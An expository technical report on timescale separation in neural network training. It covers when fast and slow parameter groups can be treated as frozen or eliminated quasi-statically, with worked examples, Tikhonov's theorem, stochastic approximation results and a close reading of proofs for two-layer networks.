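# Timescale and Scale Separation in Gradient Descent: When Part of a Neural Network Can Be Treated as Frozen

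## What does it mean to treat part of a network as frozen?

In neural network training, timescale separation is a large difference in how fast two groups of parameters change. Theorists use it to simplify problems they could not otherwise solve. They hold one group fixed, or let it drift slowly, and study how the other adapts. Engineers also freeze parameters, mostly to save memory. Both treat parameters that could have changed as constants, and this report is about when that does little damage.

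A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output. Its parameters θ, or weights, are adjustable numbers, ranging from two in a toy example to hundreds of billions in a large language model. Most networks consist of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. Squared loss, the most common choice in theoretical work, is the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets.

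Gradient descent lowers the loss L by repeatedly changing the parameters θ in small steps, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h∇L(θₖ), where the gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase and h is the step size, or learning rate. As h goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which follows dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Many theorems about training concern this flow because differential equations are easier to analyze than long sequences of discrete steps.

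This report repeatedly uses two tools from linear algebra. The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of terms, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the v's. The singular values σ give the size of each term, and the number of nonzero σ's is the matrix's rank. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the nearest point to it in that subspace. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the projection of v is QQᵀv.

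### Why hold anything still

Take the smallest possible two-layer network, f(x) = a·u·x, with one weight u in the first layer, one weight a in the output layer, and a single training example with x = 1 and target y. Under the loss ½(au − y)², gradient flow gives

da/dt = −u(au − y),  du/dt = −a(au − y).

Each equation multiplies the unknowns together, and such systems rarely have a closed-form solution when there are thousands of weights. If we hold u fixed at a nonzero value, the equation for a becomes linear. Its solution is a(t) = y/u + (a(0) − y/u)·exp(−u²t), which approaches the best possible value, y/u, exponentially.

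The same simplification applies to full networks. *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks* (Marion and Berthier, 2023) studies networks of the form f(x; a, u) = a₀ + Σ aⱼ g(x; uⱼ), where the functions g(x; uⱼ) are the network's features. With the features fixed, the output is linear in a, so the squared loss is a convex quadratic in a and training the output layer is linear regression. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, the loss has a single minimizer, a*(u).

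When u moves again, the bowl moves with it. Marion and Berthier make the inner layer learn at ε times the rate of the outer one, and for small ε they describe the network as a "linear regression with slowly evolving features". Here a is the fast group, u is the slow group, and ε is the timescale ratio, the speed of the slow group divided by that of the fast one. A small ε allows two approximations. Over a short period, the analyst can treat u as frozen by replacing it with a constant in the equations, with an error that should have a bound. Over a longer period, u has to keep moving, so the analyst instead replaces a with a*(u), the value at which a would settle if u were fixed, which is called quasi-static elimination. The next section gives the conditions under which each approximation is valid.

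### Slow, small, and without effect

An author who calls a layer "effectively frozen" may mean that its parameters move slowly compared with others, that their total movement is small compared with the size of the weights, or that their movement does not change the outcome of interest. People often confuse these claims. There are several ways to measure whether the total movement is small, which a later section covers. The claim that the movement has no effect is meaningful only if the author specifies the outcome.

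Parameters that change slowly can still change a lot. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trains a model with two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, on the single example 1 + 1 = 2, with weight decay, a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) that pulls the weights towards zero. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps, which brings the training loss close to zero. Over the next few hundred steps they move to roughly (1, 1), covering the same distance as before, about √2. The model learns to add other numbers only in this slow phase. On new pairs of independent standard normal numbers, the expected squared error is 2 at (0, 2) and zero at (1, 1). This is a small example of grokking, in which a network performs well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data. The fast variable here is the sum w₁ + w₂ and the slow one is the difference w₁ − w₂, so a group of parameters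 in this sense can be a set of directions rather than a list of weights.

A small change in a network's weights can change its output a lot. In the model f = α(w − 1), with α = 1,000 and w starting at 1, increasing w by a tenth of a percent takes the output from 0 to a target of 1. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) prove a general version of this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. If a smooth model starts with zero output and its output is scaled up by a large factor α, then over any fixed stretch of gradient flow its parameters move by an amount of order 1/α, and its output follows that of its linear approximation at the start. The model can still fit the data. They named this regime lazy training.

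Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) give a cruder demonstration with language models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set a few individual weights to zero in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, they chose weights by magnitude alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. Those models may not have such critical weights, or magnitude alone may not be enough to find them.

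A large change in the weights can also leave a network's function unchanged. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying every weight entering a hidden unit by 1,000 and dividing every weight leaving it by 1,000 has no effect on the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such symmetries, including one in the attention layers of transformers, where a matching change to the key weights cancels the effect of applying an invertible matrix to the query weights. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) documents something similar in real training, where networks of several architectures keep moving through parameter space after their performance has converged.

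Moving the weights along a symmetry leaves the network's current function unchanged but can change the rest of training. In the two-weight network above, the product au obeys d(au)/dt = −(a² + u²)(au − y). Moving from (a, u) = (1, 1) to (0.001, 1000) leaves the output the same but multiplies the speed of its next change by about 500,000.

Whether part of a network can be treated as frozen also depends on the data. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, construct large regions of parameter space within which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In one small ReLU network, the median distance they could move along directions in these regions was about 300 times that along generic ones. On other inputs the outputs may well change. In Musat's slow drift, for instance, trading w₁ against w₂ has no effect on the output for the example (1, 1) but can change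 it substantially for others. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, studies models that are linear in their parameters and divides the directions that leave every training prediction unchanged into those that alter predictions on new data and those that alter no predictions at all. Only the first kind contributes to the slow late fall in test error. The choice of metric matters too. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the critical weights of the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

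### Derived, assumed and imposed freezing

Freezing is sometimes derived, meaning that a theorem gives conditions under which the simplified system stays close to the real one. Marion and Berthier prove such a theorem for networks learning a step function of one variable. If ε is small enough, there are enough neurons, and their nonlinearity is sharp enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error is at most ξ by time T = 6/(ε(Δf)²), where Δf is a lower bound on the size of the target's jumps. The proof justifies the quasi-static elimination of the output weights, but not treating the inner layer as motionless, since the neurons nearest to each jump have to move to it.

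More often, researchers assume the freezing. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, adopt a "time-scale separation ansatz", under which the output layer is always at its optimum for the current features. They describe this as a bold simplification. They need it for their equation for how the features evolve, but not for their bound on the rank of the final features. Musat likewise isolates one part of a network by assuming that all the other parameters are already optimal for it.

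An assumption of this sort needs to be justified, and later work may justify it only in part. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023), Berthier, Montanari and Zhou proposed that a network with a fast output layer learns the constant, linear and higher components of its target one after another. They proved this in special cases but not in general. In *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026), Gerbelot and Mourrat proved the predicted timescales for the constant and linear components. But they found that the components already learned still affect the dynamics at the quadratic component, so the terms the earlier argument dropped cannot be ignored there.

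Freezing can also be imposed, when a practitioner simply stops updating some weights. The best-known case is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune a language model, that is, to continue training an existing model on a new task. LoRA keeps a pretrained d × k weight matrix W0 fixed and computes the layer's output as

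h = W0x + BAx.

The input factor A is an r × k matrix that maps the layer's input to r dimensions, and the output factor B is a d × r matrix that maps the result to the layer's d output dimensions. Training changes only A and B. In practice, BAx is also multiplied by a constant. Because r is much smaller than d and k, the update BA has low rank. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. For a square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, full training adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304.

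LoRA holds W0 fixed by design, so treating it as constant introduces no approximation error into the equations. The layer's effective weight, W0 + BA, still changes during training. Only a freezing test, which compares training with the parameters frozen to training with them free, can show whether training W0 as well would have given a better model. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Hu and colleagues report an average of 87.2 for LoRA on the model RoBERTa-base with 0.3 million trained parameters, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning with 125 million, though they took the latter figure from earlier work.

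Which parameters stay free can matter more than how many. When Subramanian and colleagues froze all of OLMo-1B except the 4,096 weights they had ranked as most important, accuracy on the science test fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. When they instead left 4,096 randomly chosen weights free in the same type of layer, it rose to 64.18%. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match that result. The number of trained parameters does not measure how far the weights they control moved.

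*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that LoRA's update stays the same when its factors A and B are replaced by VA and BV⁻¹, for any invertible V. Because of this symmetry, the distance A has moved is not enough on its own to determine how much A contributed.

### For how long, and to what accuracy

Every claim that something is frozen needs a period of training and an error tolerance, and authors do not always give them. Musat's two-weight model is simple enough to supply both. Under gradient flow the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₁ − w₂ evolve independently:

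ds/dt = −4(s − 2) − 2λs,  dd/dt = −2λd.

With λ = 0.01, the timescale ratio is about 0.005. By t = 1, the sum has closed 98% of its gap and the difference d has shrunk by 2%, so d can be treated as frozen up to t = 1 with a tolerance of 2%. By t = 50, d has lost 63% of its value and can no longer be treated as frozen. Cutting λ to 0.001 extends the 2% period to t = 10, but d still decays eventually. Someone who treated d as permanently frozen would predict the training loss almost perfectly, but their prediction of the test error would stay wrong however long training ran.

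The period when part of a network can be treated as frozen is often early in training. In the simulations in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026), one of the two variables that summarize the network changes rapidly at first while the other stays nearly constant. Both then change slowly together, so the difference in speed that justified treating one as frozen is temporary. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also describes a core that is nearly frozen only early in training.

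A slow group drifts by an amount roughly proportional to ε times the length of the run, as long as the gradients on it stay comparable in size. This is why the training time in Marion and Berthier's theorem grows like 1/ε. With the ε of 2 × 10⁻⁵ used in their simulation, and jumps of at least 1, the training time is 300,000 units of the fast group's time, which is long enough for the slow neurons to reach the positions they need to reach.

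## When does a difference in speed justify holding one group fixed?

Treating the slow group as frozen and eliminating the fast group are two limits of the same equations. For a loss L(a, u) with fast group a, slow group u and timescale ratio ε, gradient flow is

da/dt = −∇ₐL(a, u),  du/dt = −ε∇ᵤL(a, u).

In slow time, τ = εt, the same flow becomes

ε da/dτ = −∇ₐL(a, u),  du/dτ = −∇ᵤL(a, u).

For any positive ε the two versions describe the same motion, but their limits differ. As ε goes to zero in the first version, u stops moving and a moves downhill on a fixed loss surface. In the second version, the equation for a becomes ∇ₐL(a, u) = 0, which puts a at its minimizer a*(u), and u follows du/dτ = −∇ᵤL(a*(u), u). Singular perturbation theory relates these limits to the motion at positive ε. It is called "singular" because the differential equation for a becomes an algebraic one in the limit,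 so a's starting value can no longer be chosen freely.

### How long each approximation lasts

Suppose that ∇ᵤL has size at most G, that the curvature of L in every direction of a is at least κ, and that moving u by a distance d changes ∇ₐL by at most Λd. Then by time t the slow group has moved at most εGt, and the prediction for a with u frozen is off by at most ΛεGt/κ. The constant κ is the contraction rate, meaning that with u fixed, the distance from a to a*(u) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−κt). So a needs a few multiples of 1/κ to settle, and u must barely move in that time. This requires ε to be small compared with κ, up to constants that depend on the problem, and not just small compared with 1.

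Later, u has moved too far for this to work, and quasi-static elimination applies instead. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* give an example with an exact solution. A slow variable y increases at unit speed while a fast variable x obeys ε dx/dτ = −x + sin y, so x would settle at sin y if y were fixed. After the initial transient, x = (sin y − ε cos y)/(1 + ε²). This is the curve sin y, slightly flattened and delayed by about ε in slow time, or one unit of fast time. In general, the fast variable lags its moving equilibrium by roughly the equilibrium's speed divided by the contraction rate. In a gradient flow, the gradient of the loss with respect to a is zero at a*(u), so a lag of order ε raises the loss by only order ε².

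### Why the slow group's gradient needs no extra term

Moving u also moves a*(u), so one might expect the equation for u to need a correction. By the chain rule, the gradient of the reduced loss L*(u) = L(a*(u), u) is

∇L*(u) = (da*/du)ᵀ∇ₐL(a*(u), u) + ∇ᵤL(a*(u), u).

The first term vanishes because a*(u) minimizes L over a, so ∇ₐL is zero there. This is a case of the envelope theorem, which Marion and Berthier use, as do Li and Huang. We can therefore compute the gradient of the reduced loss without working out how the fast group would respond to a change in u. Ordinary training already computes ∇ᵤL at the current a, and this differs from the gradient of the reduced loss by an amount of order ε.

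The cancellation depends on both groups sharing a loss. If a minimizes the error on training data while u, such as a set of regularization strengths, minimizes the error on separate validation data, the first term generally remains, because the validation loss generally has a nonzero gradient in a at the training minimum. If the slow group u then follows only its own partial gradient, it is not doing gradient descent on the reduced loss.

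### Tikhonov's theorem

Andrey Tikhonov published the basic theorem in 1952, and I. S. Gradshtein proved a version independently. For a gradient flow, its conditions are as follows:

- For every u in the region of interest, a has an isolated minimizer a*(u).
- The curvature in a at that minimizer is at least κ, with the same κ > 0 for every u.
- The gradients ∇ₐL and ∇ᵤL and their first two derivatives are bounded.
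- The starting point a(0) lies close enough to a*(u(0)).

Then, for all sufficiently small ε and for as long as the trajectory stays in the region,

‖a(τ) − a*(u(τ))‖ ≤ c₁ε + c₂‖a(0) − a*(u(0))‖·exp(−Kτ/ε),

where c₁, c₂ and K do not depend on ε. After a transient lasting a slow time of order ε|log ε|, the fast group is within order ε of its minimizer. The slow group stays within c₃ε·exp(K₁τ) of the solution of the reduced flow, where K₁ measures how quickly the reduced gradient changes with u. That makes the reduced flow accurate to order ε over any fixed stretch of slow time.

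When a is a single number, the proof is short. The distance z between a and a*(u) satisfies ε dz/dτ ≤ −κz + Mz² + εW, where M bounds the nonlinear part of the force on a and W bounds the speed of the moving minimizer. If z starts below κ/(2M), the nonlinear term cancels at most half of the contraction. The remaining contraction balances the minimizer's movement at z = 2εW/κ, so c₁ = 2W/κ. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* also gives a sufficient threshold for ε, which here is κ²/(4MW). Halving the contraction rate κ makes this threshold four times smaller.

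### What breaks when a condition fails

**The minimizer may not be unique.** If two neurons compute the same feature, only the sum of their output weights affects the loss, and the difference can take any value. Such flat directions always exist when there are more features than training examples and no penalty on the weights. Gradient descent leaves a at its starting value along these directions, but the directions change as u moves, so a comes to depend on the path u has taken and can't be replaced by a function a*(u). Li and Huang avoid this by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on their output weights W, which makes the minimizer unique and the curvature at least λ.

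Tikhonov's estimate requires minimizers that are uniformly stable, with contraction rates bounded away from zero. *Geometric singular perturbation theory for stochastic differential equations* distinguishes these from minimizers that are only stable for each u. For example, ε dx/dτ = x − x³/3 + y is gradient flow in x on a surface with two valleys when |y| < 2/3. If y slowly falls past −2/3, the valley near x = 1 flattens out and disappears, and x jumps to the other valley, near −2. The approximation already deteriorates when y is within about ε^(2/3) of −2/3, where x's lag behind the minimizer has grown from order ε to order ε^(1/3).

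A minimum can also turn into a maximum without disappearing. In ε dr/dτ = yr − r³, with y rising at unit speed from −1, the minimum is at r = 0 until y reaches zero and at r = √y afterwards. While y is negative, r shrinks towards zero, by a factor of about 10²² if ε = 0.01, and it doesn't grow back until about y = 1. Throughout that delay, quasi-static elimination at the new minimum gives r = √y when r is actually almost zero. In real training, noise in the gradients would usually shorten the delay.

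In the two-valley example, the fast variable settles in whichever valley it starts in, and the reduced flow has to use that valley. A linear output layer trained on squared loss with independent features has only one valley, so it settles in the same place from any starting point. This is one reason theorists often choose the output layer as the fast group. A fast group made of several layers may have several valleys, so where it settles can depend on where it starts.

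Formulas for the reduced flow can look sensible even when gradient descent on the actual network would not follow them. Marion and Berthier sketch how their neurons move by replacing the smooth nonlinearity with a step function, and in this sketch the neurons move to the jumps in the target. But they point out that a network with step functions would not train, because the derivative of a step is zero almost everywhere, so the neurons would not move. Their theorem uses a smooth nonlinearity, so as stated it does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, although averaging over many data points can smooth the loss.

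**The time horizon can be too long.** The bound on the lag of a does not worsen with time, but the bound on u grows like exp(K₁τ). With K₁ = 1 and ε = 0.001, it reaches the size of c₃ after about seven units of slow time. The actual error can grow too, because two trajectories that start a distance ε apart near a ridge in the reduced loss can end in different minima. In 1966 Frank Hoppensteadt extended the theorem to infinite time for systems whose reduced flow is itself suitably stable. *A coordinate-independent version of Hoppensteadt's convergence theorem* (2016) works towards a version that does not need the system to be split into fast and slow variables, with the split case as an intermediate step. This helps with neural networks, where the slow quantity may be a combination of weights, like the difference w₁ − w₂ in Musat's model.

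### A network with two weights

The two-weight network from the previous section shows how these conditions work in numbers. Take L = ½(au − 1)², with a(0) = 0 and u(0) = u₀ > 0, and let u learn at ε times the rate of a. The flow is then

da/dt = −u(au − 1),  du/dt = −εa(au − 1).

Multiplying the first equation by 2εa and the second by 2u gives the same right-hand side, so the quantity u² − εa² never changes. It starts at u₀². Both weights grow until au = 1, at which point a = 1/u and therefore u² − ε/u² = u₀². Solving for u² gives

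u² = (u₀² + √(u₀⁴ + 4ε))/2.

The conserved quantity also gives the speed of learning. The output p = au obeys dp/dt = (1 − p)√(u₀⁴ + 4εp²), and treating u as frozen replaces the square root with u₀². The table compares the true flow with this approximation. The residual is 1 − au.

| Starting u | ε | Final u | Final a | Final a with u frozen | Time for the residual to fall 90% | The same with u frozen |
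|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 1 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.324 | 3.08 | 10 | 29 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.1005 | 9.95 | 10 | 228 | 230 |

At a learning-rate ratio of ε = 0.01, u changes by 0.5% if it starts at 1 but more than triples if it starts at 0.1. For small ε, the relative change in u is about ε/(2u₀⁴), where u₀ is its starting value, so u can be treated as frozen only if ε is much smaller than u₀⁴. For u₀ = 0.1, keeping the change below 1% requires ε to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. However small u₀ is, u ends no lower than ε^(1/4), which is 0.316 for ε = 0.01.

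The fourth power comes from how far u moves while a settles. The contraction rate of a is u₀², so a takes a time of about 1/u₀² to settle. It has to reach about 1/u₀, and the speed of u is proportional to a. While a settles, u therefore moves by about ε/u₀³, which is ε/u₀⁴ as a fraction of its starting value. Tikhonov's constant c₁ = 2W/κ gives the same fourth power. Along this trajectory the minimizer 1/u moves at a speed of at most 1/(4u₀³) in slow time, so the bound on the lag of a is ε/(2u₀⁵), or ε/(2u₀⁴) as a fraction of its initial target 1/u₀. For u₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 50 times the initial target, so the theorem gives no useful information.

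The size of the target also affects how much u changes. If the output has to reach y instead of 1, the relative change in u is about εy²/(2u₀⁴) when that change is small. With u₀ = 1, ε = 0.01 and y = 10, the exact increase in u is 27%. The learning-rate ratio alone is therefore not enough to decide whether u can be held fixed, because the starting weights and the data also affect the speeds. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a larger model exactly and shows that each layer's initial variance and learning rate act together through conserved quantities of this kind.

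The example is unusually favourable to freezing because the loss is zero once a reaches 1/u. The reduced loss is therefore zero for every positive u, so the slow flow is zero and u moves only while a is settling. If that movement is small, u can be treated as frozen for the rest of training, not just for a time well below 1/ε.

### Noisy steps

Real training takes discrete steps along gradients estimated from random samples. The corresponding theory is two-timescale stochastic approximation, and its standard theorem dates from 1997. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates it. For gradient descent the updates are

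aₙ₊₁ = aₙ − αₙ(∇ₐL + noise),  uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − βₙ(∇ᵤL + noise),

where the noise averages to zero given the past, and its variance grows at most quadratically with the size of the weights. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the weights can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise eventually averages out. The ratio βₙ/αₙ must tend to zero. Suppose also that the gradients and the map a*(u) are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate, that the weights stay bounded, and that both the fast flow at fixed u and the reduced flow have unique, globally attracting equilibria. Then, with probability one, u converges to the equilibrium u* of the reduced flow and a converges to a*(u*).

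Unlike Tikhonov's theorem, this leaves no error of order ε at the end, because the timescale ratio shrinks to zero during training, though it can shrink slowly. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) obtains its best rate with fast steps proportional to n^(−2/3) and slow steps proportional to 1/n. If the two step sizes start out equal, the ratio of slow to fast is 0.01 after a million steps. Reaching 10⁻⁶, as in the last row of the table, would take 10¹⁸ steps.

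Most training runs keep the ratio of the two learning rates fixed. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) distinguishes two limits. Shrinking both step sizes at a fixed ratio reduces the random fluctuations, whereas shrinking the ratio separates the timescales. A run with tiny learning rates and a ratio of 0.5 may follow its gradient flow very closely, but that flow need not have a fast and a slow group. Error bounds proved for each fixed ratio can also get worse as the ratio goes to zero, so a proof that covers both limits has to handle the two limits together.

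Two recent papers relax some of Borkar's assumptions. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the iterates stay bounded, instead of assuming it, by showing that the largest slow iterate so far limits the size of the fast one. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) projects the slow iterate back into a fixed region after each step and proves that the fast iterate follows its moving equilibrium with high probability over finite times.

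The requirement of unique equilibria is harder to meet in neural networks. Even the two-weight network violates it, since every positive u is an equilibrium of its reduced flow. Borkar gives stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex function as perhaps the simplest case in which uniqueness fails, and his 2024 paper shows what still holds without it. The slow group still follows an averaged equation, but the average is over long-run distributions of the fast group, and there may be several for the same u. The theorem narrows down the sets in which u can end up but doesn't determine which distribution the fast group reaches. Borkar calls finding a rule for this a remaining challenge. A later section covers how well the continuous-time picture holds for large steps and optimizers such as Adam.

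### An explicit threshold and an ansatz

Cirrincione and Kumar (2026), in *Collapse-Free Prototype Readout Layer for Transformer Encoders*, apply Tikhonov's theorem to an encoder, which turns text or images into vectors, and a small set of learned reference vectors called prototypes. A readout layer represents each encoded vector as a weighted average of the prototypes. The prototypes P are the fast group and the encoder weights θ are the slow group, with ε = η_θ/η_P, the ratio of their learning rates. The theorem assumes that P converges at rate μ_P when the encoder is fixed and that the curvature of the reduced loss is at most L. If ε < μ_P/L and ε is also "sufficiently small", the joint system has a locally exponentially stable equilibrium with distinct prototypes. Because of the second condition, ε < μ_P/L alone does not guarantee this result.

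The proof also has ε in the wrong place. On the prototypes' timescale, s = η_P t, the gradient flow is dθ/ds = −ε∇_θL and dP/ds = −∇_PL, where L is now the loss. The appendix instead has ε dθ/ds = −∇_θL, which makes the encoder the fast group. Setting ε to zero then puts the encoder at equilibrium for the current prototypes, whereas the theorem assumes that the prototypes reach equilibrium for the current encoder. In the standard form, ε multiplies the derivative of the fast group, as in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, where the output weights are fast.

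Moving ε to the prototypes' derivative corrects the elimination step, because the prototypes then stay within order ε of their equilibrium if Tikhonov's other conditions hold. Exponential stability still does not follow, because it also requires the reduced loss to curve upwards in every direction at the equilibrium, which an upper limit on curvature does not ensure.

Under gradient flow on a shared loss, a minimum with positive curvature in every direction is locally stable for any positive learning rates. Near the minimum, the matrix DH determines the motion, where D is the diagonal matrix of learning rates and H is the matrix of second derivatives. DH has the same eigenvalues as D^½HD^½, which are all positive. Stability therefore doesn't require a small ε, although a small ε does make the elimination accurate.

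Cirrincione and Kumar also tested five ratios between 0.001 and 1 on images of handwritten digits. The prototypes stayed apart at ratios up to 0.1 and collapsed together within 50 epochs at a ratio of 1. The result supports using a small ratio in that setup, but it does not test the bound μ_P/L, which they acknowledge cannot be computed directly. They describe the encoder in this test only as PCA, which is normally a fixed projection. If it was fixed here, the test did not train a slow encoder.

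Li and Huang make no such claim. Their derivation assumes an optimal output layer as an ansatz, with no ε and no error bound. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* also uses an ansatz, but it defines its fast and slow rates as averages over the simulated trajectory, so ε can at least be measured. The next section covers theorems for particular networks, which can go further, though Gerbelot and Mourrat do not track explicit constants for ε in theirs.

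The simplest case of Li and Huang's model has one example, one feature φ and one output weight w. The objective is ½(wφ − y)² + (λ/2)w² + (μ/2)φ². The best output weight is w* = φy/(φ² + λ), and w approaches it at rate φ² + λ. While φ is small and its own penalty has a negligible effect, φ grows at a relative rate of about εy²/λ, and w* grows with it. Since w approaches w* at a rate of about λ during this period, it lags behind by a relative amount of about εy²/λ². Their ansatz of a fast readout is therefore accurate early in training only if ε is much smaller than λ²/y². With y = 1 and λ = 0.01, ε must be well below 0.0001.

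## What has been proved for networks whose output layer learns faster?

Tikhonov's theorem assumes that the curvature of the fast problem has a lower bound κ and that the trajectory stays where this bound holds. In a network, the curvature depends on the features, which change during training, so a proof has to show that the bound continues to hold. A few papers have shown this for two-layer networks with a fast output layer, or avoided the need to, each in a narrow setting.

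### Neurons that move to the jumps of a step function

Marion and Berthier work with a target f* that is constant on each of n pieces of the interval from 0 to 1. The shortest piece has length Δv, the smallest jump has height Δf, and |f*| is at most M, where M ≥ 1. Their network is

f(x; a, u) = a₀ + Σ aⱼσ((x − uⱼ)/η),

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Neuron j adds a step of height aⱼ at position uⱼ, and η is the width over which the step rises. The heights are the fast group and the positions are the slow group. The positions start at independent, uniformly random points and the heights start at zero.

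If the steps are very sharp and every piece contains at least two neurons, the best heights for given positions are easy to find. Between two neighbouring neurons the network is constant, so it can match f* exactly unless a jump lies between them. Only the two neurons flanking a jump have nonzero heights. If they lie at distances p and q from a jump of height J, they add ½J²pq/(p + q) to the loss, and in slow time τ the distances shrink as

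dp/dτ = −½J²q²/(p + q)²,  dq/dτ = −½J²p²/(p + q)².

The sum p + q shrinks at a rate of at least J²/4. Since it starts below 1, one of the two neurons reaches the jump by τ = 4/J². The theorem's time bound is 6/(Δf)², which leaves room for the errors from positive ε and η.

The nearer neuron moves faster. Dividing one equation by the other shows that q³ − p³ stays constant, so if the neurons start at distances p = 0.01 and q = 0.03, the farther one is still 0.0296 away when the nearer one arrives. If they start almost equally far away, at 0.0299 and 0.03, they end up only 0.0065 apart, about a ninth of their original separation.

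Near ties matter because the spacing of the neurons controls the conditioning of the fast problem. If two neurons are a distance d apart, raising one height and lowering the other by the same amount changes the output only on an interval of length about d, so the loss changes little. The curvature in that direction is at most d/2. Marion and Berthier prove that if Δ, the smallest gap between neighbouring neurons, exceeds 2η, the curvature is more than Δ/8 in every direction. The smallest gap therefore determines the contraction rate up to a factor of four.

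Their proof has to keep the gaps open during training. It requires a starting gap of at least D, rules out near ties at every jump, and then shows that no two neurons come closer than D/2 before the jumps have been found. With two neurons on every piece, D ≥ 32η and a small enough ε, this gives

‖a(t) − a*(u(t))‖ ≤ 3M√(m+1)·exp(−Dt/16) + 2¹⁷M³(m+1)³ε/D².

The first term covers the initial transient, in which the heights start at zero, possibly far from a*(u(0)), and close the distance at a rate of at least D/16, the curvature bound for a gap of D/2. The second term covers the lag behind the moving minimizer. One factor of 1/D comes from the contraction rate and the other from the minimizer's speed, because when two neurons nearly coincide, a small shift in their positions can change the best heights a great deal. Halving the smallest gap therefore quadruples the bound on the lag.

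### How small ε has to be

The theorem asks for m ≥ (6/Δv)(4 + log n + log(1/δ)) neurons, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. That is enough to put at least six random neurons on every piece, with high probability. It does not depend on the error ξ one is willing to accept. The step width η and the timescale ratio ε must then be small enough, and for ε the threshold is

ε ≤ C₂δ²/(M⁴(m+1)^(17/2)) · min(δ(Δf)²/(m+1), ξ),

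with C₂ = 2⁻³⁶ in the proof.

The spacing accounts for just under half of the exponent 17/2, more than any other source. The smallest gap among m random points is typically about 1/m², and the proof uses D = δ/(6(m+1)²), so the factor 1/D² in the lag contributes (m+1)⁴. The lag already had a factor of (m+1)³, and converting an error in the heights into an error in the loss contributes another (m+1)^(3/2).

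For m = 20, the factor (m+1)^(−17/2) is about 6 × 10⁻¹², before any constants. Marion and Berthier ran an experiment with 20 neurons and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and stochastic gradient descent recovered a target with six pieces almost perfectly. The theorem does not apply to this run at any ε, because it needs six neurons on each of the six pieces, which would take 36. For this target, with M = 4, Δf = 1 and Δv = 0.15, the theorem requires at least 324 neurons if δ = 0.1. With that many neurons and ξ = 0.01, the threshold for ε is about 8 × 10⁻⁴¹.

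Training at such a ratio is impossible in practice, and the experiment suggests it is unnecessary. Averaged over twenty runs, training went from succeeding to failing near ε = 0.1. Part of the discrepancy arises because the proof controls all the heights equally well. Two heights that settle slowly because their neurons nearly coincide affect the output only on the short interval between those neurons, so their error adds little to the loss. The proof also bounds the extra loss by a multiple of the distance ‖a − a*‖, although near a minimum the extra loss grows with the square of that distance. The theorem establishes that a sufficient ε exists for a fixed number of neurons and shows how a bound on it depends on the problem, but it is useless for choosing a learning rate.

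With ε = 1 and everything else the same except the number of steps, training failed. All the neurons moved, several gathered at the same jumps, and one jump was left without a neuron. The difference arises because the gradient for a neuron's position uⱼ is proportional to its height aⱼ. With a small ε, the heights settle first, and neurons away from the jumps have heights near zero, so they stay roughly where they are. With ε = 1, the neurons start moving while their heights are still wrong, which can leave a gap that no neuron later fills.

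The run at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁵ took 180 million steps to converge, and the run at ε = 1 took a million. Most of the extra steps are avoidable, because the run with the smaller ε gives similar results with a step size 100 times larger. Marion and Berthier saw the same contrast in two and ten dimensions, and with ReLU networks fitting piecewise linear targets, though their theorem covers none of these cases.

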